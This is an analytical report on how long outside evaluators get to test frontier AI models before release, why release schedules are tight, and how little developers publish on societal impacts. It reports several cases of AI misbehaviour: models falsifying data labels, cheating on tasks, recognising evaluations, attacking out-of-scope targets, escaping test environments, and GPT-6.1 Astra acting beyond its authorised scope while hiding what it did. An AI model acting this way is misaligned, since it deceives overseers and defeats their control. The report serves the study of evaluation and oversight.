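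METR had 15 days or three weeks to evaluate o3, the model in the Financial Times report. So not every evaluator had "just days", though this doesn't refute the eight people's account, since they may have had less time than METR.

A fairer comparison follows one evaluator's work with one developer over time. METR had 6 days with o1-preview, 7 days with GPT-4.5, up to three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for 8 days and delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after getting access. Neither series shows an overall decline. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues also saw some recent improvement in time frames, but they still described the usual allowance as days rather than weeks.

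UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models seems instead to have declined. It had under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 days for Opus 4.5 and 3 working days for Opus 4.6. In June 2026, it tested the launch version of Claude Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes results after about two days of work but doesn't make clear how long the institute had in total. In September, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. That model did get some outside testing, since Anthropic describes a partner observing it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it.

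The figures therefore fit a sharp drop better than a steady decline across the industry, with the long programmes for GPT-4 and GPT-4o giving way to much shorter windows by September 2024. Reported windows since then range from three days to four weeks, with no clear trend. GPT-4 does look exceptional, but it is harder to say how large the drop was because nobody has published how long a typical GPT-4 tester had.

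### What evaluators could not do in the time

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on the Monday. Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, which Chen quotes, Apollo decided to give no formal assessment "at this stage" because it expected the necessary experiments to take "a significant amount of time" to develop. The first checkpoint arrived twelve days before the launch, but Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that.

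Giving no assessment was probably better than publishing a thin one, which readers could have mistaken for evidence that the model was safe. But Anthropic then launched the model without a formal opinion from Apollo, an outside group that specialises in testing for deception. It is unclear how much the length of the testing window was to blame, because Apollo lacked suitable experiments and nobody has said how many more days it would have needed to build them.

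Seven months later, Apollo did report results for GPT-6 Astra, after three days of testing, two of them with high-throughput access. According to OpenAI, Apollo used six test environments. In one of them, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm bad data would do.

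Apollo judged that these low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given the limited window and the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra remarked on being evaluated in its reasoning in 50.6% of samples. Three days were evidently enough for 30,000 automated runs of a single task, but another 30,000 would hardly have helped. Apollo needed a test that Astra was less likely to recognise as a test, which people have to design.

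UK AISI had similar trouble with Astra. It could not complete its evaluations of how easily monitors can follow what Astra is doing when it uses tools to work through a task, and it said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The institute also found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope in simulated cybersecurity exercises. It was still running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. At launch, it didn't know whether Astra did this only because it suspected a simulation, which bears directly on how dangerous the behaviour is.

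These cases fit Charnock and colleagues' general account of testing for dangerous capabilities. In one to three weeks, evaluators can use basic prompting, red teaming and public benchmarks to find obvious vulnerabilities. They usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build custom software around the model or rerun tests that failed. The same limits would probably apply to an outside group studying bias or emotional dependence.

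A window of about three weeks allowed more. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra went as follows:

- On 26 October, SecureBio got access.
- Four days later, it delivered preliminary findings.
- On 6 November, after another week, OpenAI supplied updated versions of the launch candidate.
- SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of the model, without the separate filters that block dangerous biological content, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Earlier models had refused such requests even without these filters. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection.

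An eight-day window like the one for GPT-5.5 would have been long enough for the discovery but not for the retest, since the updated versions arrived on the eleventh day. This is perhaps the best evidence in the record of what evaluators can do with an extra two weeks. The example is about security, but a bias problem that shows up on a benchmark could be found, fixed and checked in the same way, while a problem that takes a month of use to appear could not.

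Outside evaluators sometimes don't get to check the final version of a model. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. However, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

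More time would not remove every limit on evaluation. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated on software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR's main measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take humans. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with a very large margin of error, if those attempts were excluded. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

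METR might have narrowed that range with more time to repair its tasks. It was more worried about whether future models will look better behaved because they are, or because they have learned to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible to check in a traditional evaluation before release, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. More time alone wouldn't provide that access, so this concern supports embedding assessors more than it supports lengthening evaluation windows.

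### What the figures leave out

The table includes only published durations, and many are unpublished. METR describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in some detail, including access to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning, but gives no dates. OpenAI reported that Apollo had three days with Astra, but did not say how long SecureBio, the security company Irregular or the four private red-teaming organisations that looked for ways around Astra's safeguards had.

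It is hard to know whether these gaps make the average window look too short or too long. Evaluators with too little time have a reason to mention it, because it explains their thin results, while those with plenty of time may not, which would make the average look too short. But an evaluator whom a company turns away has no window to report, so a case like Mythos 5.1 is left out of the average instead of counted as zero, which makes the average look longer.

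The end of a window can also be unclear. Red teamers worked on GPT-4o until late June 2024, about six weeks after its launch. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 and wrote that it was "continuing to test during the preview period", in a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-5.6*. If the window ends on the first day that customers can use the model, it ended when the preview came out. But if only some customers had the preview, the later testing could still have influenced the wider release.

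Evaluators also don't always test the model that is released. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint. Apollo tested a version of Astra that was "near-final" and that OpenAI described as representative. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer windows make this problem worse, because a model can change considerably over a month. A company that gives access earlier therefore has to either freeze the model earlier or let evaluators repeat some of their work on the final version, as OpenAI did with SecureBio.

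The strongest defence of short windows is that a new version of a familiar model needs less testing, because evaluators already have their tests and a baseline to compare it with. Charnock and colleagues accept that basic access might be enough for a minor update. OpenAI applied this reasoning to GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model related to Astra. Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the lower of two biological risk thresholds, so OpenAI skipped separate testing for the higher one, which seems sensible.

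In practice, evaluators have not consistently had more time with more novel models. Apollo had three days with Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. SecureBio had 22 days with a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and found no distinct step change in its biological capabilities. The comparison is rough because the two evaluators were asking different questions, but if novelty decided the length of a window, one would expect Apollo's to have been longer.

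### Windows for societal impact work

None of the evaluations in the table is labelled as societal impact work. The early programmes come closest. OpenAI asked the outside experts on GPT-4 to probe the model and "generally provide feedback", instructions broad enough to have included some social harms. Later evaluators had narrower tasks. In its report on GPT-5, METR listed persuasive abilities and "widespread societal use" among the risks it had not assessed.

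OpenAI did some related testing of its own on Astra. It used software to simulate users in long, deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and measured the share of Astra's replies that complied with the company's safety policies. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. OpenAI also tested how Astra treats users under 18, including whether it encourages emotional reliance.

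OpenAI didn't publish how long any of this took. Since the users were simulated, the tests could probably run in days, but they can't show whether real people grow dependent on the model. The windows in the table offer no precedent for how much time companies give an outside group to study that before a launch.

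## Why the time before release is short

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each launch a new top model every eight to eleven weeks, which leaves little time for studies of people. Several pressures within and between the companies keep the schedule tight. The evidence on those pressures is mostly about launches in general or security, and very little is about societal impact work.

### The pace of releases

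The table covers January 2025 to November 2026. It includes models, among them public previews, that were the strongest general-purpose models their developers offered the public at launch. It excludes small, coding-only, image and voice models, as well as updates under the same version number. The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support. The Anthropic dates come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models* for launches up to June 2026, and from Anthropic's *Release notes* for Fable 5.1. The Google dates, in the third row, come from Google's dated log for developers.

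| Company | Releases | Days between releases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (16 April 2025), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December), GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | 113, 97, 29, 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 76 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November), Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September) | 87, 75, 55, 56, 73, 70, 42, 12, 84 | 70 |
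| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February 2025), 2.5 Pro (25 March), 3 Pro (18 November), 3.1 Pro (19 February 2026), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 August), 3.8 Flash (2 September), 4 Argon (13 October) | 48, 238, 93, 89, 63, 23, 20, 41 | 56 |

OpenAI's median changes little with the choice of models and dates. Adding GPT-4.5, from February 2025, makes it 75 days. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, and counting from that date makes the median 72 days. Anthropic has since launched Fable 5.2, which would put Anthropic's median between 63 and 72 days. Its Opus 5, from July, isn't counted because Anthropic judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5.

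Google's figure is much less reliable because it depends on whether Flash models, the company's faster and cheaper line, are counted. Google launched only Flash models between February and October 2026, although it called 3.5 Flash its most intelligent model for some kinds of work. Leaving out the Flash models raises the median to about 165 days. Including OpenAI's cheaper models lowers its median, because it released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

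A study that takes longer than the gap between releases describes a model that its developer has already replaced. At the median pace, the well-prepared 35-day trial would finish in time if it started on launch day, but the 139-day version would finish about two models late. Real studies have had this problem. The Sierra Leone trial was using Gemini 3 Pro when it ended, and its results came out on 15 May 2026. Google had shut down the developer preview of that model on 9 March, 111 days after launching it.

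Models can also change or become unavailable in the middle of a study. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it automatically sent requests for the March preview to the new version. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after launch because of a US export-control directive, and began restoring it on 1 July. A four-week trial of Fable 5 that started on launch day would have lost access to the model in the first week.

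Developers can use old models for longer than the public can. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after 119 days, but developers can use it until April 2027. Researchers can still rerun a bias benchmark on it, but they can no longer study how ordinary ChatGPT users behave with it.

When releases come this quickly, holding a model back for testing can take up much of its time as the company's best model. If that time would be 70 days, a 35-day trial could use up half of it, unless the next model is delayed by as much. A short gap between releases doesn't strictly require a short testing window, though, since a company can test its next model while it sells the current one.

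### What shortens the window

Late changes in post-training shorten the time testers have with the final model. A company can adjust a model's behaviour in days, whereas pre-training is slow and costly to repeat, and it has good reasons to keep making adjustments until launch. SecureBio, for example, had the updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for only 11 of its 22 days with the model, although that late change was an improvement. Companies also change models after launch. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini after less than a week, when its automated monitoring detected more flagged content.

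Companies also plan launches while they are still testing the models. OpenAI was still testing GPT-5.6 when it announced on 26 June 2026 that it would make the model generally available soon, and it did so 13 days later. Such an announcement isn't necessarily binding, but anyone who wants a delay then has to justify it. An evaluator with an uncertain result has to argue for disappointing customers who already expect the product.

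Rivals' launches are probably a stronger pressure. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 that month, 29 days after GPT-5.1, the shortest gap in its row of the table. The timing fits a rushed response, though GPT-5.2 may have been nearly ready anyway.

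Launches that fall close together are weaker evidence of a race, because the timing could be coincidence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra on three consecutive days in September 2026. But the table has sixteen launches between 5 February and 17 November 2026, and if the companies had picked those dates at random, three would have fallen within three days of each other about one time in eight.

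Waiting also delays revenue. By the time a model is in testing, its developer has already paid to train it but earns nothing from customers. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers, so a new flagship is also a reason to subscribe. A model may have very little time to earn money as the newest one. Google gave Gemini 3.7 Flash an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of 2026, but replaced the model with 3.8 Flash after 20 days and deprecated 3.7 Flash on 8 October.

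AI may be shortening development by helping to build its successors. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Those figures measure activity, and more experiments don't always mean faster progress. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

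OpenAI reported that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the work researchers hand to agents. AI may therefore speed up experiments more than decisions about launches.

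Safety concerns could lengthen the time before release. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, but the newest models can manipulate this reasoning and sometimes work without writing it out.

Launch dates are weak evidence of a speed-up. Anthropic's median gap between launches was 75 days up to the end of September 2025 and 63 days afterwards, based on only nine gaps. Faster research could also lead to bigger improvements in each new model rather than earlier launches. Impact research on the previous model would then be less likely to apply to the new one.

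### The race as a game

Qi explains the effect of rivalry with a preemption game, a contest in which both players would like to wait but each loses out if the other moves first. It has these assumptions:

- Two identical developers start at the same time, and each chooses one release date.
- Quality rises with waiting, but by less and less. Harm to society falls as quality rises.
- The first to release takes more than half the market, whatever the quality of the second product. If both release together, they split it equally.
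- Money is worth less the later it arrives, and developers ignore the harm.

A developer's payoff from releasing at time *t* is:

payoff = market share × quality × e^(−rt)

Here *r* is the rate at which money loses value the later it arrives. In Qi's numerical example, *r* is 0.1, quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−t), and the first developer gets 70% of the market. The time units are arbitrary, but a model reaches 63% of its maximum quality after one unit.

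A developer with no rival would release at time 2.40, when quality stops growing fast enough to justify waiting longer. The market is worth 0.715 at that point, so two developers who both waited until then would get 0.358 each.

Neither can rely on the other to wait. If one releases slightly earlier than the other, it takes 70% of the market and gets about 0.50, leaving the other with 0.215. The other therefore plans to release slightly earlier still, and so on. Each earlier release lowers the quality of the first product, which makes being first less valuable. The undercutting stops at a release time of 0.38, where being first is worth 0.215, the same as releasing second at 2.40.

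A planner who cared about the whole of society would see no benefit in one developer beating the other. The planner would weigh better products and less harm against the drawbacks of delay, and in the example would have both developers release at 2.64. A model released at 0.38 does about 90 times as much harm as one released at 2.64. Rivalry accounts for most of the difference in timing, since a lone developer that ignored harm completely would still wait until 2.40.

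The larger the first developer's advantage, the earlier the first release. With an equal split, no developer has a reason to rush. With the same formulas, a 60% share for the first developer moves the first release to 0.72, and a 90% share moves it to 0.08.

Qi concludes that both developers release at time 0.38, but this doesn't follow from the payoffs. If both released then, each would get about 0.153, and either could get 0.215 by waiting until 2.40 instead. So we should expect one developer to release far too early and the other to follow much later. The payoffs still support Qi's argument that the first release will be premature, but not the prediction that rivals will launch almost simultaneously. The cluster of launches in September 2026 therefore can't count as support for the game.

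The game also leaves out repeated releases. Across the three companies in the table, the median gap between consecutive launches in 2026 was 14 days, and an advantage that lasts two weeks is worth less than a permanent 70% share. In the example, the second developer's model is almost three times as good as the first developer's but gets only 30% of the market, which seems unlikely when customers can switch. The game has no lawsuits or damaged reputations either.

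The weakest assumption for societal impact is that harm always falls as quality rises. A better chatbot might make people more dependent on it, and a model with stronger skills can do more damage. Waiting in this game also means developing the model further without studying anyone, so a developer could wait as long as the planner wants and still know nothing about the model's effects on schools.

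### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety frameworks allow for competitive pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world anyway and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk.

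The clause requires OpenAI first to confirm that the rival's release has happened and changed the risk. OpenAI must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last requirement should prevent a complete collapse of standards. Still, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these requirements, when it has a commercial reason to decide that it has.

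Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026 when, according to Qi, it gave up its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models if its safety work fell behind the models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, explained that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

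Kaplan's argument is reasonable for a catastrophe that any one developer could cause, but less convincing for harms that depend on how many people use a particular product. If a chatbot makes its users lonelier, delaying it spares the company's users during the delay, unless they all move to something equally bad. But these frameworks cover severe or catastrophic harms and don't require companies to study loneliness or jobs, so companies have no such requirement to relax.

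Pachocki has argued for making such frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors and government agencies to enforce them. Kahn points out that Pachocki also thinks the need to build defences is the best argument for training much smarter models quickly. Pachocki still hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was nearly ready. The simple version of the game wouldn't predict this decision. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

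In internal testing, GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done, said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The model used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done.

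News reports disagree about whether OpenAI cancelled the model or delayed it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites The New York Times for the claim that OpenAI had scrapped the release. The headlines of Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) and Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) describe a delay. Gangwar calls it a cancellation but doesn't rule out a later launch.

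Later events fit both descriptions. By late November, endoflife.date still had no entry for GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers who expected a better Astra in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer. OpenAI also made the wait easier by launching the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day of the conference.

OpenAI paused some training on its latest models after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was pausing parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber abilities but would eventually release it. OpenAI later made a separate decision to slow the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as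 GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

These decisions show that a company can change its launch plans after a bad test result, even when it has strong rivals. How often this happens is unclear, because companies have little reason to publicise the doubts they overrule. OpenAI was also under heavy criticism over models that had broken out of their test environments, so releasing another badly behaved model could have hurt it more than losing a few weeks of sales.

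Outside researchers welcomed the decision but wanted others to be able to check such decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to pass the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

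OpenAI said it stopped the launch because of deception and unauthorised actions, and it did not report wider effects on society as a reason. The two evaluations allowed a quick comparison with the previous model, which most societal studies do not. OpenAI could likewise stop a launch if a new model scored worse than the previous one in the company's simulated conversations about emotional reliance.

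## Who does social impact work, with what resources, and what they publish by release day

Anthropic has a team dedicated to studying AI's effects on society. At the end of 2025, the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000 people, according to *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025).

Deep Ganguli came from Stanford University and started the team alone about four years earlier. Its members have studied elections, discrimination, persuasion and the economy. Around Claude's launch in March 2023, the team relied on testing models beforehand to anticipate how people would use them. After Claude gained millions of users, the team began studying how people were actually using it, with Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic.

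The nine people therefore mostly research effects in general, and Anthropic hasn't published how much time they spend assessing particular models before launch. Some of their work is used in those assessments. In late 2024, they built the infrastructure for testing how people could misuse Claude in elections, and the company's safety team used the results to set its priorities. Anthropic says the nine-person team turns its findings into new evaluations and changes to Claude's behaviour. Staff elsewhere in the company also work on social harms, so more than nine people are involved in total.

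Most of the team members Field spoke to said they struggled with time and resources because they had more ideas than they could pursue. They meant working hours, not days before a launch. If all nine spent a five-day week working only on a finished model, they would put in 45 person-days. Either a second week or nine more colleagues would double that to 90. The colleagues could cover more languages or write several tests at once, while the extra week would help more with steps that have to happen in order, such as retesting after a fix.

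The team also wanted its research to have more influence on Anthropic's models and products. Ganguli often discussed how to achieve that in monthly meetings with Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist. Anthropic has to approve what the team publishes, although Ganguli said the leadership had always supported it. The team has published some unflattering results, including that Anthropic's safety filters had missed a network of spam bots.

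### Money for research in general

Anthropic has since moved its societal impacts team into a larger organisation, the Anthropic Institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Institute also includes the Economic Research team and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do. Anthropic named three founding hires but gave no headcount or budget, so the latest public figure for the societal impacts team seems to be nine people, from December 2025. A total for the Institute would be hard to compare with that figure because it would include the Red Team, which mainly studies capabilities.

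One of the three hires, Zoë Hitzig, joined to connect Anthropic's economic research with the training and development of its models, which could bring the research closer to a launch. Hitzig is an economist who previously studied social and economic impacts at OpenAI. The other two hires are working on AI and the rule of law and on how very powerful AI could change the economy.

In June 2026, Anthropic pledged $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will support research trials and evaluations of public policies that the company considers promising (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). A further $150 million will go to a fellowship programme for people early in their careers. Anthropic gave few details, but neither sum appears to be for assessing models before release.

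Assessing a model could cost far less. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial received $100 for completing a month of chatbot use. At that rate, paying the 900 participants in the well-prepared 35-day trial would cost $90,000, less than 0.05% of the fund. Salaries and advertising might multiply the cost several times, but it would still be small for a frontier developer. The company would probably find it harder to leave a checkpoint unchanged for five weeks.

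### The other large developers

Field reports that Anthropic's big competitors, including OpenAI and Meta, have no direct equivalent of its societal impacts team. Some of them still do this kind of work. OpenAI employed Hitzig and helped to run the four-week trial of ChatGPT. Google took part in the classroom trial in Sierra Leone, and Google DeepMind published its own framework for evaluating social effects. Such work seems to be spread across research, policy and product teams, which makes it hard to count the people or money involved. These projects studied effects in general, and two of them tested products that were already public.

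Some companies have closed or split up teams that did this work. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Meta split up its Responsible AI team that November and moved most of its members to generative AI work. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. These changes made the work less visible, but they are weak evidence of how much of it stopped, since people can continue similar work on other teams.

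### What developers publish with a new model

The companies' publications are easier to compare. Reuel and colleagues examined the technical reports, system cards, blog posts and other material that developers published with 186 model releases between 2018 and September 2025. They also collected 248 sources that appeared after a release. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers evaluated both their own models and other companies' models.

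They scored the sources on the seven base-level categories in the taxonomy by Solaiman and colleagues:

- 0 for no reported evaluation.
- 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the company checks for bias.
- 2 for a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little about the method.
- 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly or repeat it.

The rules for environmental and financial costs were more lenient, because a developer could get a 1 just for naming its chips or saying how long they ran. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them independently scored the same item, they gave the same score 85% of the time, so the scores are a fairly reliable measure of detail. They don't measure quality, so a developer could get a 3 for thoroughly describing a bad test.

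The table shows how often developers left out each category at release and how many third-party evaluations followed. A third-party source that covers many models can count many times.

| Category | Release reports with nothing on it | Later third-party evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
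| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Developers covered moderation labour, the work of people who label data and review harmful material, in only 15 of the 186 releases (8%). Third parties didn't cover it at all, because only developers and their contractors have the information. Information about energy use is also hard to get. One company interviewee complained that some data centre operators won't reveal even a site's postcode, although its power consumption can depend on its location.

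First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average and third-party ones 2.64, but that comparison exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues scored every release in all seven categories, so a developer that published nothing on privacy got a 0 for it. Third-party sources were included because they had evaluated something, so they had little chance of scoring 0. About two-thirds of the scores for release reports are zeros (873 of 1,302). Based on the published averages, developers scored about 1.7 in the categories they did cover at release, which is still well below the third-party average.

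The 0.77 also appears to include evaluations that developers published later. The averages for release reports alone work out to about 0.56, so the typical reader on release day, without the 248 later sources, had even less information than a score of 0.77 represents.

Reuel and colleagues' statistical model shows a clear difference between first and third parties in six of the seven categories. They write that the difference persists in all seven, but they found no third-party evaluations of moderation labour, the remaining category, to compare with.

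Large developers vary a lot. The scores below are averages for everything that each company published with its models at release.

| Company | Releases | Bias | Environmental costs | Moderation labour | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Microsoft | 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.70 |
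| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

Anthropic has the lowest average of the five companies, even though it is the one with a dedicated societal impacts team. The team publishes much of its work separately from model releases, and Anthropic published nothing on environmental impact or moderation labour with any of its nine releases. Meta's high average depends heavily on environmental reporting. Meta reported strongly on bias for three earlier models but mentioned it only vaguely with its most recent release in the sample.

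Weighted by the number of releases, the quarterly averages for environmental reporting fell from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in the first nine months of 2025. The averages for bias fell less steadily, from 0.94 to 0.57 over the same period. In the last quarter studied, the bias average was 1.09, the highest since early 2023, although it was based on only eleven releases. Some of the change must come from new developers entering the sample, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same company, naming Google, Anthropic and Meta.

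### Whether lack of time explains the gaps

Reporting on social impact became thinner while testing windows were becoming shorter. The average across all seven categories fell from 0.84 in 2022 to 0.42 in 2025. Companies may have reported less because they no longer had time to study social impact.

Lack of time doesn't explain the pattern of gaps well. All seven categories are base-level, so many of the tests are quick, and a company can report its electricity use or what it pays data workers without any tests. Yet moderation labour is the least reported category, and environmental reporting fell further than any other. If time were the main problem, companies would probably have kept reporting these and cut the slower tests.

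Developers with less commercial pressure don't do consistently better either. Non-profit organisations averaged 0.56 at release, the same as companies. Universities averaged 0.77 and government organisations 0.36, but across only eight and eleven releases respectively. Universities and non-profits reported much more about environmental costs than companies did, but less about bias. This evidence is suggestive at best, because these organisations usually have smaller budgets, which could cancel out the benefit of a less rushed schedule.

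Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in autumn 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each, about why developers report so little. Only five worked at companies, while two worked at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts. The interviewers showed them the reporting trends and asked for explanations. This probably gives better accounts of motives than a survey would, but it also means that people were explaining a pattern the interviewers had already pointed out.

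Several interviewees thought companies lacked a reason to do social impact work. One model designer at an American company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias received reasonable attention but wasn't a priority, and that the company played it down in the current political climate. This would explain why a test can disappear from a company's reports even though it is cheap and somebody knows how to run it.

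Fear of bad publicity encourages companies to test for offensive output, but it can also stop them from publishing what they know. A screenshot of a chatbot using a slur can embarrass a company immediately. A university researcher told the interviewers that businesses focus on toxicity for this reason and pay less attention to bias or unequal performance. Half of the release reports covered sensitive content, more than covered any other category. A company interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

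Missing methods are a third cause. The university researcher said that bias depends heavily on context and that there were no evaluations for it. That seems too strong, since Reuel and colleagues counted 465 third-party evaluations of bias, though many may miss what matters in a particular setting. The same paper attributes the thin reporting on privacy and moderation labour to a lack of reliable methods. This is not very convincing for labour, because the paper lists existing standards for fair data work, and a company could report its workers' pay and countries without any new method. Privacy is a better example, because it is hard to test for every way a model might reveal personal data.

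Understaffing is the cause most closely related to a lack of time. A non-profit interviewee mentioned a shortage of research personnel, much as Anthropic's team did. An evaluator at a company in France said designing new evaluation frameworks was "incredibly time consuming." In the published interview quotations, only this evaluator blames time, and the complaint is about developing methods, which staff can do between launches. Another colleague or a few months without other duties would help them more than a longer testing window.

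The interviewers listed time first among possible barriers, before legal risk, damage to reputation and resources. Interviewees therefore had an obvious opportunity to complain about short testing windows, but none of the published quotations mentions them. This is only weak evidence that the windows don't matter, because one of the researchers selected the quotations to help explain the reporting trends, and the complaint might have come up in some interviews without making it into the paper.

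Incentives seem to best explain the fall in environmental reporting, since developers had already shown they could do it. For bias, a shortage of good methods and staff probably matters too. Lack of time before release may still prevent a company from following up a surprising result or checking more languages. Time matters much more for studies of loneliness or learning, but Reuel and colleagues excluded people- and society-level evaluations, so their results can't show how many such studies a longer window would produce.

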